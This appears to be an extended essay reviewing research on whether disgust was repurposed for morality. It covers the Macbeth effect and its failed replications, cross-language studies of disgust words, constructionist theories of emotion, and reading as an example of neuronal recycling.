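Nichols's account covers acts that are already physically disgusting, such as spitting. But people also use the language of dirt for acts that aren't. They call a bribe dirty money and promise to clean up a corrupt city, and the Mandarin term for a thief means "a pair of dirty hands", according to Scientific American's *Washing Hands Reduces Moral Taint*. The embodied metaphor account is that people talk this way because they understand moral purity through their experience of having a clean body. This explanation doesn't require an inherited emotion.

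### Wrongdoing as dirt

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson developed the underlying theory. Lee and Schwarz (2021), in *Grounded procedures*, explain that abstract subjects like morality are hard to think about, so people borrow ideas from things they know through their senses. The two become linked because they occur together in early life. For example, a toddler may hear the same cross voice after smearing food on a wall and after hitting a sister. From then on, the child can think of wrongdoing as a kind of dirt that can stain a person and be washed off. The theory also holds that people understand affection through bodily warmth.

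On the metaphor account, a wrong only has to bring dirt to mind, whereas Kelly's account requires it to trigger disgust. If people think of guilt as a kind of dirt, washing should relieve it. Evolutionary accounts don't make this prediction, because disgust evolved to keep people away from germs, and a wrong such as cheating in an exam leaves no germs to wash off.

The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because if moral disgust brings contamination sensitivity with it, people who are disgusted with themselves might also want to wash. Lee and Schwarz (2011) suggest that both accounts may be right, because similarities between physical and moral disgust could have given rise to the metaphor, which then affects people's thinking even when they feel no disgust. But if washing didn't relieve guilt, that would count against only the metaphor account.

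### Four experiments with students

*Washing away your sins* (2006) did much to make the account famous. In it, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist described a "Macbeth effect", named after Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth, who tries to scrub imaginary blood from her hands after a murder. The participants were all undergraduates at Northwestern University, and PSU Psychology's *A replication failure* reprints the details of what they did.

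In the first study, 60 students described either something ethical or something unethical they had done, then completed word fragments such as W _ _ H and S _ _ P, which could become "wash" and "soap" or unrelated words such as "wish" and "step". Those who had recalled a misdeed produced more cleaning words (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time).

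In the second study, 27 students copied out a story by hand, supposedly for research on handwriting. The narrator, a lawyer, finds a document that a rival badly needs and, depending on the version, leaves it on the rival's desk or shreds it. Students who copied the shredding version then rated soap, toothpaste and other cleaning products as more desirable than the other students did (p = 0.01). The two groups' ratings of products such as batteries and chocolate bars were no different.

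In their third study, Zhong and Liljenquist asked 32 students to recall a good or bad deed, then offered them an antiseptic wipe or a pencil as a free gift. They reported that 67% of those who recalled a bad deed took the wipe, compared with 33% of the others (p = 0.03). No division of 32 people into two groups gives both percentages, but 12 out of 18 and 4 out of 14 (29%) would produce the reported test result. If those were the real numbers, one more person in the first group choosing the pencil would have made the result non-significant.

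Only the fourth study tested whether washing relieves guilt. In it, 45 students used a computer to describe a misdeed, and 22 of them then used an antiseptic wipe, supposedly as a precaution after touching a public machine. Everyone rated their emotions, including guilt, shame and regret, and then heard that a desperate graduate student needed unpaid volunteers. Of those who had used the wipe, 41% offered to help, compared with 74% of the others (p = 0.025). The students who had used the wipe also reported less of the emotions that usually follow a misdeed. Zhong and Liljenquist inferred that the wipe had restored their moral self-image, so they no longer needed to make up for what they had done.

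The study lacked the comparison group needed to support that inference. All the participants had recalled a misdeed, so the wipe might have made people less helpful whatever they had recalled. The metaphor also doesn't clearly predict less helping, because people who feel purer might try to live up to that feeling. Zhou, Chen and Zhuang (2024), in *The effect of physical cleansing on moral activities*, note that some researchers have found more moral behaviour after cleansing and others less.

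*Out, Damned Spot* (Earp, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment that seemed to support the metaphor in more detail. People who had typed a malicious lie in an email preferred hand sanitiser to other products, while people who had told the lie by voicemail preferred mouthwash. Disgust at lying does not obviously explain why people preferred to clean the part of the body they had used to lie.

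### The replications

Earp and colleagues assumed the Macbeth effect was real and wanted to know whether it extended to organic products and products associated with self-control. Their pilot study found no effect even for soap. They then repeated the copying study three times, with samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original.

In Britain, 153 students copied the story by hand. Their ratings of the cleaning products averaged 3.08 out of 7 after the shredding version and 3.09 after the helpful one. In the other two experiments, 148 Americans and 269 Indians retyped the story online and added the missing punctuation. The Americans' average rating was slightly higher after the shredding version (4.41 against 4.23) and the Indians' slightly lower (5.25 against 5.46), but neither difference was significant. Retyping may affect people differently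 from copying by hand, but that can't explain the British result.

Two other teams had already tried to replicate the paper's studies. Fayard and colleagues repeated the last two in 2009 with some changes, and Gámez and colleagues repeated all four in Spain in 2011. The table gives the effect sizes that Lee and Schwarz report. Each is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. Positive numbers are in the predicted direction.

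| | Original | Gámez and colleagues | Fayard and colleagues | Earp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting cleaning products after a misdeed | 1.00 | −0.02 | – | −0.01 (UK), 0.13 (US), −0.22 (India) |
| Taking the wipe after a misdeed | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.11 | – |
| Volunteering less after using a wipe | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.23 | – |

The result of the copying study has not been replicated. FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failure in Many Labs 2 (2018), in which many laboratories repeated the same studies. Across 7,001 participants, the average rating of the cleaning products was 3.95 after either story, so any effect was trivial at most.

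The evidence against the other studies is less conclusive. The Spanish results for the wipe and for volunteering were fairly large, but the samples were too small for the results to be statistically significant. Before choosing a gift, Fayard's participants rated their own conscientiousness on 183 items, which may have made them all think about their virtues and faults. FORRT also lists one successful replication, in which cleaning relieved moral emotions and reduced willingness to help in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Compulsive washing is common in this disorder, so these patients may respond to washing differently from other people.

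The best evidence therefore counts against the claim that thinking about wrongdoing makes people want to wash. But none of the five replications in FORRT's list is a comparably large test of whether washing relieves guilt.

In a related experiment, Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 that people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film judged other people's wrongs less harshly. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* explains the reasoning that feeling clean should have the opposite effect to feeling disgusted. An American replication by Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan found an effect size of −0.02, compared with 0.85 in the original. Lee and Schwarz point out that other attempts to replicate the 2008 paper succeeded but received much less attention.

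### Why small studies exaggerate

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results and leave others unpublished. It distorts the published evidence most when samples are small. An experiment with 27 people can reach significance only if the two groups differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the true difference were 0.2, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least fourfold, and a reader who saw only the published studies would think the effect was large.

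Zhong and Liljenquist reported four studies that all reached significance, which looks suspicious. Even if the true effects were as large as the ones they reported, four studies of this size would all reach significance only about one time in eight. They may have been lucky, or they may have left out other studies or analyses.

*The Relationship Between Immorality and Cleansing*, a meta-analysis, combined 15 studies of whether thinking about wrongdoing makes people prefer cleaning products. The average effect was 0.17, but in studies by independent laboratories it was 0.07 and not significant. Publication bias would produce a gap like this, although independent teams may also have changed something that affected the results.

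### From washing away sins to washing away luck

Lee and Schwarz think the metaphor and disgust accounts were too narrow. They propose that cleaning is a "grounded procedure" of separation. Physically separating dirt from the hands helps people mentally separate an experience from themselves, so that it has less influence on what they do next. The experience doesn't have to be immoral, disgusting or even unpleasant.

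Their most striking example is an experiment on gambling. People usually bet less after a losing streak and more after a winning streak. Both effects disappeared when people washed their hands with soap, but not when they merely examined the soap. Guilt and disgust can't explain why washing would remove the effect of a winning streak.

Lee and Schwarz also studied people who had just chosen between two equally attractive music albums. After such a choice, people tend to like the chosen album more and the rejected one less, but those who tried out a hand soap after choosing did not. Across all the replications and original experiments, the average effect was small (0.20). One modified replication found no effect, which Lee and Schwarz say is because it reminded participants how they had rated the options before choosing.

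The theory makes falsifiable predictions. For example, real washing should have a stronger effect than imagined washing, and other acts of separation, such as throwing something away, should work too. But in *Grounded procedures in mind and society*, their reply to critics, Lee and Schwarz add two conditions: people must have the relevant experience in mind when they wash, and must think of what they are doing as cleaning. These conditions are reasonable. Lee and Schwarz didn't expect frequent hand-washing during the COVID-19 pandemic to relieve guilt about unrelated misdeeds, for instance, because people were thinking about infection. But the conditions can also be used to explain away any failed replication, unless researchers check, before seeing the results, what participants are thinking about.

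Tybur and Lieberman (2021) think that disgust theory can explain more than Lee and Schwarz allow, and that the effects of cleansing are narrower than Lee and Schwarz claim. They also object that Lee and Schwarz don't separate what a mechanism evolved to do from its byproducts. This distinction matters especially for gambling. A feeling of relief after removing contaminants could be useful and might extend to bad luck as a byproduct, but it is harder to see why it would extend to good luck.

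If Lee and Schwarz are right, even a reliable effect of washing on guilt would be poor evidence that moral disgust exists, because washing would have a similar effect on how people feel after a losing streak, which involves no moral wrong.

### Is there an effect to explain?

Lee and Schwarz rely on a meta-analysis of more than 500 effects. They calculate that it would take several hundred thousand unpublished null results to make the average effect statistically nonsignificant. But this calculation assumes that researchers analysed and reported the published experiments fairly, and it doesn't show whether the average effect is large enough to matter.

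Ropovik, Sparacio and Ijzerman (2021), in *The lack of robust evidence for cleansing effects*, argue that the theory has no effect to explain. They analysed the p-values of replications reported as successful. When an effect is real and samples are adequate, many p-values should fall far below the usual threshold of 0.05. If they cluster just below it, researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Ropovik and colleagues concluded that selective reporting was the most likely explanation for the successful replications.

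Lee and Schwarz reply that this analysis covered only seven effects, left out the original studies and used some wrong p-values. They say that the same method, applied correctly, supports a real effect. Seven effects are too few to discredit several hundred. But leaving out the original studies was sensible, since nobody doubts that they reported significant results.

The published version of the meta-analysis, *Wipe it off* (2024), covers 230 experiments with 42,793 participants. The average effect was 0.315 before correction for publication bias, and between 0.103 and 0.331 afterwards, depending on the method. If the true average is near the bottom of that range, an experiment needs about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments in the meta-analysis had fewer than 200 on average, so most would be too small to detect it reliably on their own.

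Cleaning probably has an effect in some of these studies, since even the lowest estimate is above zero. But an average across gambling, album choices and moral judgments can't show that washing relieves guilt, or outweigh the failure of a particular result to replicate with 7,001 people. A large preregistered version of the fourth study, in which half the students recalled a neutral event, would be more useful than another correction to the existing data.

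### Moral disgust without washing

The failed replications do little to weaken the co-opt thesis, which is mainly about how people react to norm violations. Someone can find a murderer disgusting without thinking that the murderer could wash the crime off. When Rozin had people rate second-hand sweaters, they disliked the murderer's sweater even though it had been laundered, which suggests the opposite. The facial reactions to unfair offers don't depend on washing either. Earp and colleagues still considered the evidence for some link between moral and physical purity "large and compelling", although the Macbeth effect had been part of that evidence and now adds very little.

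The failed replications also leave part of the metaphor account intact. People could think of wrongdoing as dirt, and teach their children to, even if using a wipe doesn't make them feel less guilty. To test whether describing wrongdoing as dirty affects how children learn norms, researchers could teach two groups the same new rule for a game, calling violations "dirty" in one group and "unfair" in the other. A few weeks later, they would offer each child a toy that belonged to a rule-breaker. If the children who had heard "dirty" were more reluctant to touch it, purity language would be one answer to Cochrane's question about how disgust first attaches to an offence that involves nothing disgusting.

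## Naming disgust across languages: is there one emotion to repurpose?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that no brain circuit or bodily state is common to every case of disgust, and that the word covers varied events that people have learned to group together. All the accounts of co-option so far assume instead that disgust is one thing that evolution, culture or learning could direct at new objects. If Barrett is right, there was never a single emotion to co-opt, although some of the reactions involved, such as nausea, might still have acquired new uses.

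### How a brain might construct disgust

In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida contrast their constructionist theory with typological ones, which assume a universal set of emotions and look for the features that define each. In earlier constructionist theories, people start with a general feeling, called core affect, and turn it into a particular emotion by applying a concept to it. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* describes core affect as a blend of valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). In these theories, the same unpleasant feeling could become disgust beside a blocked drain and anger in an argument.

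Barrett's current theory treats core affect (valence and arousal) as something the brain works out, along with other features, and no longer as a starting ingredient. In this theory, the brain's main task is to manage the body's energy without direct access to the causes of the signals it receives. It therefore uses similar past situations to predict what the body should do and what it will feel. Sensory signals then confirm or contradict these predictions, and the brain learns from its errors.

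Suppose someone opens a lunchbox that was left in a hot car for a week. The smell is like that of rotten food they have encountered before, so the brain prepares the body to pull back. Their stomach tightens, and they experience disgust. If their stomach tightened in the same way on a ferry, they would experience seasickness.

The past situations don't need to share any physical feature. Barrett and Lida compare emotions to the category of food. People eat grasshoppers in some situations and kill them as pests in others. Similarly, an angry person may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, and these cases all count as anger because they serve a similar goal. A child whose parents say "disgusting" about both nappies and liars could therefore learn a concept that covers both from the start, so disgust would not have to spread from one to the other.

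Barrett and Lida expect so much variation that few observations could count against their view. But if people learn emotion concepts partly through language, the boundaries of disgust should differ between languages.

### Translating "disgust"

Haidt and colleagues pointed out that many languages use one word for both physical and moral disgust, which suggests that the connection is more than a quirk of English. But dictionary translations of "disgust" may not cover the same things. In *The Words for Disgust in English, Korean, and Malayalam Question Its Homogeneity*, 30 native speakers of each language rated their reactions to stories. The ratings differed significantly between languages for stories about disgust, but not for those about anger, fear or sadness. The English word covered bad tastes, sources of infection, blood, sex and moral violations, while the Korean and Malayalam words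 were narrower. Groups of 30 are too small to show that the words for the other emotions are equivalent.

Speakers of Hindi and Malayalam use the usual translations of "disgust" mainly for moral violations. This is a problem for the argument that the English word shows a physical reaction expanded into morality. The expansion could still have happened, since these languages may have other words for the physical reaction. In North Indian languages, people also speak of "doing" *ghṛṇā*, or disgust, to someone, often meaning the practices by which privileged castes avoid contact with Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable. Here the word describes a way of treating people as well as a feeling.

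Smithsonian magazine's *The Meanings Behind Words for Emotions Aren't Universal, Study Finds* describes a comparison of nearly 2,500 languages in which words for emotions, not just disgust, often varied in meaning. But valence and arousal distinguished emotions across language families, as constructionists would expect.

The way researchers ask about disgust can exaggerate the differences, though. In one comparison, 517 people in Hong Kong, Germany, Palestine, Spain and the United States described disgust, or its nearest equivalent, in their own words. Bugs were the only feature that at least 15% of every group mentioned. But when another 653 people rated a fixed list of features, all five groups considered vomit, faeces, mould and dirty bathrooms typical. They also agreed on rape, incest and child abuse, but not on any wrong without a bodily element. People evidently recognise many examples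 they don't think to list.

These ratings suggest a concept with a shared bodily core and social additions that vary between places, much as Rozin would predict. A constructionist could reply that people everywhere could learn similar concepts because everyone has to deal with vomit and toilets. Parkinson (2023) adds that emotion words shape how people see their own and others' emotions, and so can change those emotions. Using one word for reactions to dung and to fraud might make English speakers experience the two as more alike.

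### Sacrilege with and without germs

Many stories about violations of the sacred also involve something physically disgusting, such as the one about cleaning a toilet with the national flag. In *Disgust and the Sacred*, Kollareth and Russell (2019) separated the two by writing four versions of each story, which involved sacrilege, exposure to pathogens, both or neither. In one set, a man either uses an object as a doorstop or urinates on it, and the object is either a precious work of art or a large silver crucifix.

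The participants were 80 American students and 80 Malayalam-speaking students in Kerala, India. They rated from 0 to 7 how strongly an observer would feel each of ten emotions. One was "grossed out", because earlier research had found that English speakers use this phrase, unlike the word "disgust", mainly for physical disgust.

| | Grossed out | Disgust | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sacrilege nor pathogens | 1.12 | 2.10 | 2.49 |
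| Pathogens only | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| Sacrilege only | 1.29 | 2.63 | 3.42 |
| Both | 3.43 | 3.64 | 3.86 |

Adding pathogens to an ordinary offence made the observer seem much more grossed out. Adding sacrilege barely changed this rating, but it increased ratings of anger and, to a lesser extent, disgust. The pattern was similar in both countries.

The sacrilege in these stories was fairly mild, and the participants were rating someone else's feelings. Kollareth and Russell therefore ran a second study, in which 120 American and 120 Indian Christians rated their own reactions to new stories. On a scale from 0 to 7 for how much a story broke a religious rule, the sacrilegious versions scored 5.17 and the others 0.62. Participants were again grossed out by pathogens but not by sacrilege alone.

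The main weakness is that "grossed out" may be too narrow, just as "disgust" may be too broad. Someone who felt slightly sick at the crucifix doorstop might still find it odd to call the act gross. Kollareth and Russell describe an earlier American study by Royzman and colleagues that is less open to this objection because it also asked about physical reactions and facial expressions. It also found that sacrilege without pathogens provoked anger rather than core disgust.

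The word "disgust" doesn't seem to be just a synonym for anger either. When Kollareth and Russell considered ratings of disgust and anger together, each separately predicted how immoral people thought the sacrilege was, about equally strongly among the Americans (0.24 for disgust and 0.22 for anger). Being grossed out did not predict it. In *Just an Anger Synonym?*, Gutierrez, Giner-Sorolla and Vasiljevic similarly concluded that people's use of disgust words for moral offences mostly follows their anger but is also somewhat connected with the disgusted face.

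### Two faces for one word

In 1971 Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen identified disgust as one of six basic emotions, each with a facial expression that people in different cultures recognise. But the standard photograph of disgust may not be the best picture of physical revulsion. In *The word disgust may refer to more than one emotion*, Yoder, Widen and Russell (2016) also offered participants a "sick face", that of someone about to vomit.

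In Yoder and colleagues' first study, 44 people matched three faces to various events. In the second, 120 people matched four faces to eight kinds of physical disgust and six kinds of moral violation. In both studies, people most often chose the sick face for physical disgust. For moral violations, they most often chose the standard disgusted face or, when it was available, an angry one. The researchers conclude that if a facial expression is part of an emotion, physical and moral disgust are separate emotions.

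Speakers of English, Hindi and Malayalam all associate one facial expression with unclean substances and a different one with moral violations. This counts against the idea that the two produce the same emotion. It is also a slight problem for constructionists, because English speakers distinguish the two expressions even though English has one word for both reactions.

Choosing a photograph shows what people think a face means, but they may not make that face themselves. Chapman's recordings of muscle activity suggest a closer connection, but they covered only a small part of the face, so they can't show whether players who received unfair offers also looked as though they were about to vomit.

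### A cluster with no core

Strohminger calls disgust a "psychological nebula", with no definite boundary, clear internal structure or single centre. None of the functions associated with disgust belongs to it alone. Grooming, for example, also helps people avoid disease, and it needn't involve disgust. Some concerns also belong to several categories at once, such as sexual purity, which can involve infection, mate choice and morality.

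Strohminger also doubts the standard divisions of disgust into types. Rozin and Haidt's group began with seven types and later reduced them to four, but acknowledged even in its original paper that people's answers to questions about a single type were not very consistent. According to Nautilus, Strohminger likens Rozin's account to a parfait, a layered dessert, and worries that it hides a more complicated evolutionary history.

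Strohminger's view is much less radical than Barrett's. Strohminger thinks disgust is a human universal and that other animals have fragments of it. Someone who accepts this can still say that disgust acquired new triggers, but should not assume that every trigger produces the same set of reactions. Barrett rejects the assumption that the reactions have any built-in emotional meaning.

### The case for a built-in system

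Rats without a cortex still accept sugar and reject quinine, so the lower brain alone can make an animal reject a bitter taste. Newborn humans also reject bitterness before they could have learned a concept of disgust. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects more generally that Barrett's theory is not based on rewards and punishers, which Rolls thinks produce emotions and give animals their goals. Bitterness is an example of a punisher that works without a concept.

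But a constructionist can accept all this and still deny that the rat is disgusted. Distaste is a fairly simple reflex, and most researchers who believe in a disgust system also distinguish disgust from distaste, so they need evidence of a more flexible system that responds to sights, smells and thoughts as well as tastes.

Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*, argue that there is one emotion to repurpose. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had identified seven primary emotional systems in mammalian brains, including ones for fear, rage and care, but left out disgust, which he considered more like hunger. He required a primary system to have built-in triggers, organise behaviour and bodily changes, filter incoming information and remain active after the trigger has gone. It also had to respond to thoughts, influence them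 and be relevant to psychiatric illness.

Tolchinsky and colleagues think disgust meets these criteria. For instance, it can change how appealing a food is, and the change can outlast contact with whatever caused the disgust. They also think disgust can occur without nausea, as when someone touches something slimy. They regard moral disgust as the basic system combined with more complex thoughts.

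Tolchinsky and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the system partly because they worked with rats, which can't vomit. Researchers have since identified retching-like behaviour in mice and switched off specific neurons to study it. This makes the circuits easier to investigate, but Tolchinsky and colleagues distinguish inflexible reactions such as retching from disgust itself. The evidence is therefore better for built-in parts of disgust than for a built-in whole, and they acknowledge that their case needs more experiments.

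*A proximal perspective on disgust* proposes a single form of disgust that several processes can produce. People feel it in its pure state during a stomach illness. Certain sensations, such as particular smells or textures, can activate it directly. People also learn to anticipate these sensations from a distance, and can simulate disgust by imagining it, often with other emotions mixed in. On this model, disgust at fraud could be a faint imitation of feeling ill combined with a lot of anger. That would explain why people call fraud disgusting but rarely feel grossed out by it.

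### Is disgust a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone recognises it. Gold is one because all gold has the same atomic structure. Barrett thinks disgust is more like the category "weed", which isn't a natural kind because a plant is a weed only if somebody doesn't want it there.

Kelly treats disgust as a stable cluster of properties that tend to occur together, such as the gape, nausea, withdrawal and a sense of contamination. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a cluster can be a natural kind if some mechanism causes its properties to occur together, even if individual members lack some of them. For Kelly, this mechanism is the merged system for avoiding poisons and parasites.

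To test this, researchers could measure all four reactions in the same people across many triggers. If Kelly is right, the reactions should rise and fall together more closely than the trigger's unpleasantness alone would explain. So far the evidence is mixed. Avoidance and stomach rhythm vary separately in children, but the brain pattern that Gan and colleagues found appears in response to tastes as well as pictures. A constructionist could reply that this pattern is an average, and that different brain activity may produce disgust on different occasions.

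van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, argue that constructionism and theories of basic emotions can complement each other because they address different questions. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject this. They say that it wrongly divides emotions into objective bodily states and subjective feelings, and that the two approaches rest on incompatible assumptions.

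### Co-opting the parts

The two sides can agree on a smaller claim about co-option without settling this dispute. Constructionists deny that a gape always means disgust, but they can accept that some bodily mechanism makes people gape. They can therefore ask whether the gape, nausea or the contamination rule acquired a new use, without assuming that the other two did as well.

Reactions to unfair offers are reasonable evidence that people reuse the facial expression of disgust, or at least its raised lip. The evidence that wrongs cause nausea even when they involve nothing physically disgusting is much weaker, and the studies of sacrilege count against that claim.

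Strohminger cites studies in which people preferred not to touch the belongings of war criminals or paedophiles, as if the objects were contaminated. But people also value objects that celebrities have touched, which has nothing to do with disgust. Strohminger points out that nobody knows whether the idea that touch passes something on from a person to an object began as a defence against germs and then spread, or was a general habit of thought that became part of disgust. If it was a general habit, reluctance to touch a war criminal's belongings would not show that any part of morality came from disgust.

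The smaller claim, that the parts of disgust can acquire new uses separately, is easier to defend but predicts less. If disgust is a package, someone who grimaces at a cheat should also be reluctant to touch the cheat's belongings. Under the smaller claim, we can infer little about the reluctance from the grimace and must explain separately how each arose. People might, for example, learn the grimace from their parents and learn whom to avoid touching from a religious rule.

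It also leaves open whether moral disgust exists. Bollard's *Is There Such a Thing as Genuinely Moral Disgust?* sets two conditions. The reaction must be a genuine form of disgust, and it must respond to what makes the act wrong. A raised lip alone wouldn't meet the first condition, and revulsion at the urine on a crucifix wouldn't meet the second. Constructionists would object to the first condition, since they don't think disgust has a fixed form for a moral version to match. But anyone who says that "the same emotion" spread from dung to fraud has to show that this condition is met.

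Kelly's ethical argument also depends partly on the package. He told Nautilus that disgust should have no authority in moral judgment, partly because it stigmatises and dehumanises people. This warning may not apply to someone who calls a tax fraud disgusting but feels mostly anger. It clearly applies to caste, where a rule against contact can degrade people whether or not those who follow it feel sick.

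## Reading: what a well-studied case of circuit reuse shows

Nobody recorded how the parts of disgust acquired new uses, if they did. Reading is a much better documented case of reuse. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago (Ventura 2014, *Let's face it*), and until recent centuries most people's ancestors couldn't read. Natural selection had no time to build a brain circuit for reading, so readers must use circuits that exist for other reasons. Researchers can also watch the change happen as children learn to read, and compare literate adults with adults who never learned.

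### The visual word form area

In skilled readers, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain, towards the back left, responds strongly to writing in a script they know. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France (2006), it responds more to words than to strings of consonants, so it is sensitive to how letters combine as well as to the letters.

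The area is in roughly the same place in all good readers, whatever their writing system, according to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*. The same page describes a patient with epilepsy who developed pure alexia, a loss of normal reading in someone who can still speak and write, after surgeons removed the area. Hannagan (2015) adds that blind people who read braille by touch use much the same area.

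Ventura gives several reasons why the brain processes words there. The surrounding cortex favours whatever is at the centre of gaze, it can recognise a shape despite changes in size or position, and it has fairly direct connections to language areas. Using a type of MRI, researchers at the Brain and Spine Institute in Paris found that the letter region has especially strong links with areas for understanding and producing speech, while the face region has more links with areas involved in emotion and social life.

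Writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a reading organ. Similar brains and similar schooling are enough to produce this consistency in people all over the world. If writing were a million years old, the same consistency would look like good evidence that selection had built such an organ. A response to wrongdoing could likewise be much the same in New Zealand, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom without any genetic change having linked it to morality.

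### Illiterate adults and late readers

*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) compared 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults without having gone to school, and 31 had learned as children. The late learners were important because most earlier imaging studies had compared schooled and unschooled people, and so couldn't separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

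A scanner tracked blood flow in the participants' brains, as a sign of activity, while they looked at sentences, meaningless letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The better people read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to letter strings, and reading performance accounted for about 47% of the variation in this response between people. Late learners had the response too. Among literate people it didn't increase with reading skill, so a moderate amount of practice, even in adulthood, seems to be enough to establish it.

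Literacy was also associated with changes elsewhere in the brain. In the primary visual cortex, better readers responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, presumably because Portuguese is written in horizontal lines. A region that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people.

### Do words displace faces?

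In the illiterate adults, the area that responds to words in readers responded to faces, tools and other objects. If learning to read repurposes this area, those responses might weaken. Dehaene and colleagues found some sign of this, as the area responded less to faces in literate adults than in illiterate adults from similar social backgrounds (p = 0.003). However, the two groups had only 11 and 10 people, and the trend across all 63 participants was not significant (p = 0.09).

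In good readers, the response to faces was weaker only in the cortex around the spots that responded most strongly to faces, and not in the spots themselves, as if reading had stopped the response from spreading. This difference appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. Late learners gained the response to words without losing much of the response to faces, perhaps because their visual cortex was already less flexible or because they read less.

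Following children over time is a better way to study this. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school. Responses to words emerged in parts of the brain that had earlier responded weakly to tools, close to but distinct from the parts that responded to faces. These parts kept their earlier responses and gained a stronger one to words. The group was small, but each child's scans could be compared with their own earlier ones, which wasn't possible in the study of adults.

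A weaker response to faces in one patch of cortex doesn't necessarily make people worse at recognising them. Dehaene and colleagues raised that possibility but didn't test it, and they found that responses to faces were further to the right in better readers, so face processing may have moved. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* even points to a benefit. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, which suggests that they normally take in a face as a whole, and literacy increased this difference.

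### How specialised is the area?

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the visual word form area processes the appearance of text or responds to the task of reading. Chauhan, McCook and White found evidence for both in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* (2024). They showed 16 adults English words, made-up words and unfamiliar characters with similar visual features. The area responded more to letters than to unfamiliar characters even when people ignored both and watched for a colour change at the centre of the screen. When people tried to read, the area responded more to words and less to the unfamiliar characters.

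The visual word form area may also be more than one area. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* found three clusters on the left side that responded selectively to words in detailed scans of 19 people. According to *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, the area's location is stable within one person but differs between people, so averaging many brains can make the area look more uniform, or less selective, than it is in any of them.

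These findings complicate the claim that reading reuses older cortex, but they don't cast doubt on it. Readers reuse several patches of cortex and their connections, and how these respond depends partly on what the reader is trying to do. The same may be true of disgust, which would be a problem for researchers looking for a single region that responds to both wrongdoing and vomit.

### Exaptation

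In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word because they thought biologists too often took a trait's current use as evidence of its origin. Darwin had already warned against this, using the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull as an example. The gaps help the mammal through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too.

Gould and Vrba's most memorable example is the spotted hyena. Females have a clitoris as large as a penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The leading hyena expert Hans Kruuk inferred that the female anatomy evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that it began as a side effect of high levels of male hormones. On their account, selection favoured these hormones because they made females large and dominant, and the greeting made use of the anatomy later. Female spotted hyenas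 do have as much of these hormones in their blood as males. In the two other hyena species tested, females have lower levels than males and lack the enlarged clitoris. But Gould and Vrba admitted that selection for the greeting could instead have raised the hormone levels, with large size as the side effect.

Fossils can sometimes settle the order of events, as they did for feathers. Unfortunately, emotions don't fossilise.

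Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, argued that exaptation is too easy to assert. Gould had accused other evolutionists of telling "just-so stories", and they replied that calling something an exaptation without further detail is also a just-so story. They want anyone who makes such a claim to identify the original trait, the process that co-opted it, and its current biological function. They also listed 30 discoveries about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, and couldn't find one that came from thinking about exaptation. That comparison was a little unfair, since many more psychologists had been looking for adaptations, but their three requirements are sensible.

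Reading doesn't meet the third requirement, and Buss and colleagues don't think it should count as an exaptation. They think it is too recent for selection to have co-opted anything, so people must have done the co-opting themselves, using abilities and motives they already had. Kelly's co-opt thesis is clearer about the original trait and the new function than about the process, because gene-culture coevolution could mean that genes account for most of the change or almost none of it.

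### Neuronal recycling

In 2007, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a theory that fits reading much better. They argued that a cultural invention needs a "neuronal niche", a circuit that is flexible enough to change and whose existing function is close enough to the new one. The circuit can acquire the new function without any genetic change, but its earlier biases limit what form the invention can take and how easily people learn it.

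One consequence is that culture should adapt to the brain. In *Your Brain on Books*, an interview with Cook, Dehaene cites Marc Changizi's finding that the world's scripts all draw on the same set of basic shapes. These shapes are also common in natural scenes, such as where the edges of objects meet, and monkeys have neurons that respond to shapes like T, L and Y. Presumably scribes kept the characters that readers found easy to recognise.

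Circuit reuse also implies that the raw materials for reading should exist in animals that don't read. French psychologists reported in 2012 that baboons could learn to tell words from nonwords. In a follow-up described by MIT, Dehaene and James DiCarlo studied neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of the monkey visual system that identifies objects. The monkeys had no training with letters, yet a simple statistical model could use the activity of these neurons to tell words from nonwords about as well as the baboons had.

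The theory also explains why people learning to read often confuse *b* with *d*. A tiger facing left is as dangerous as one facing right, so it makes sense for a visual system to treat mirror images as the same. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* suggests that literacy is part of what leads people to tell letters from their mirror images.

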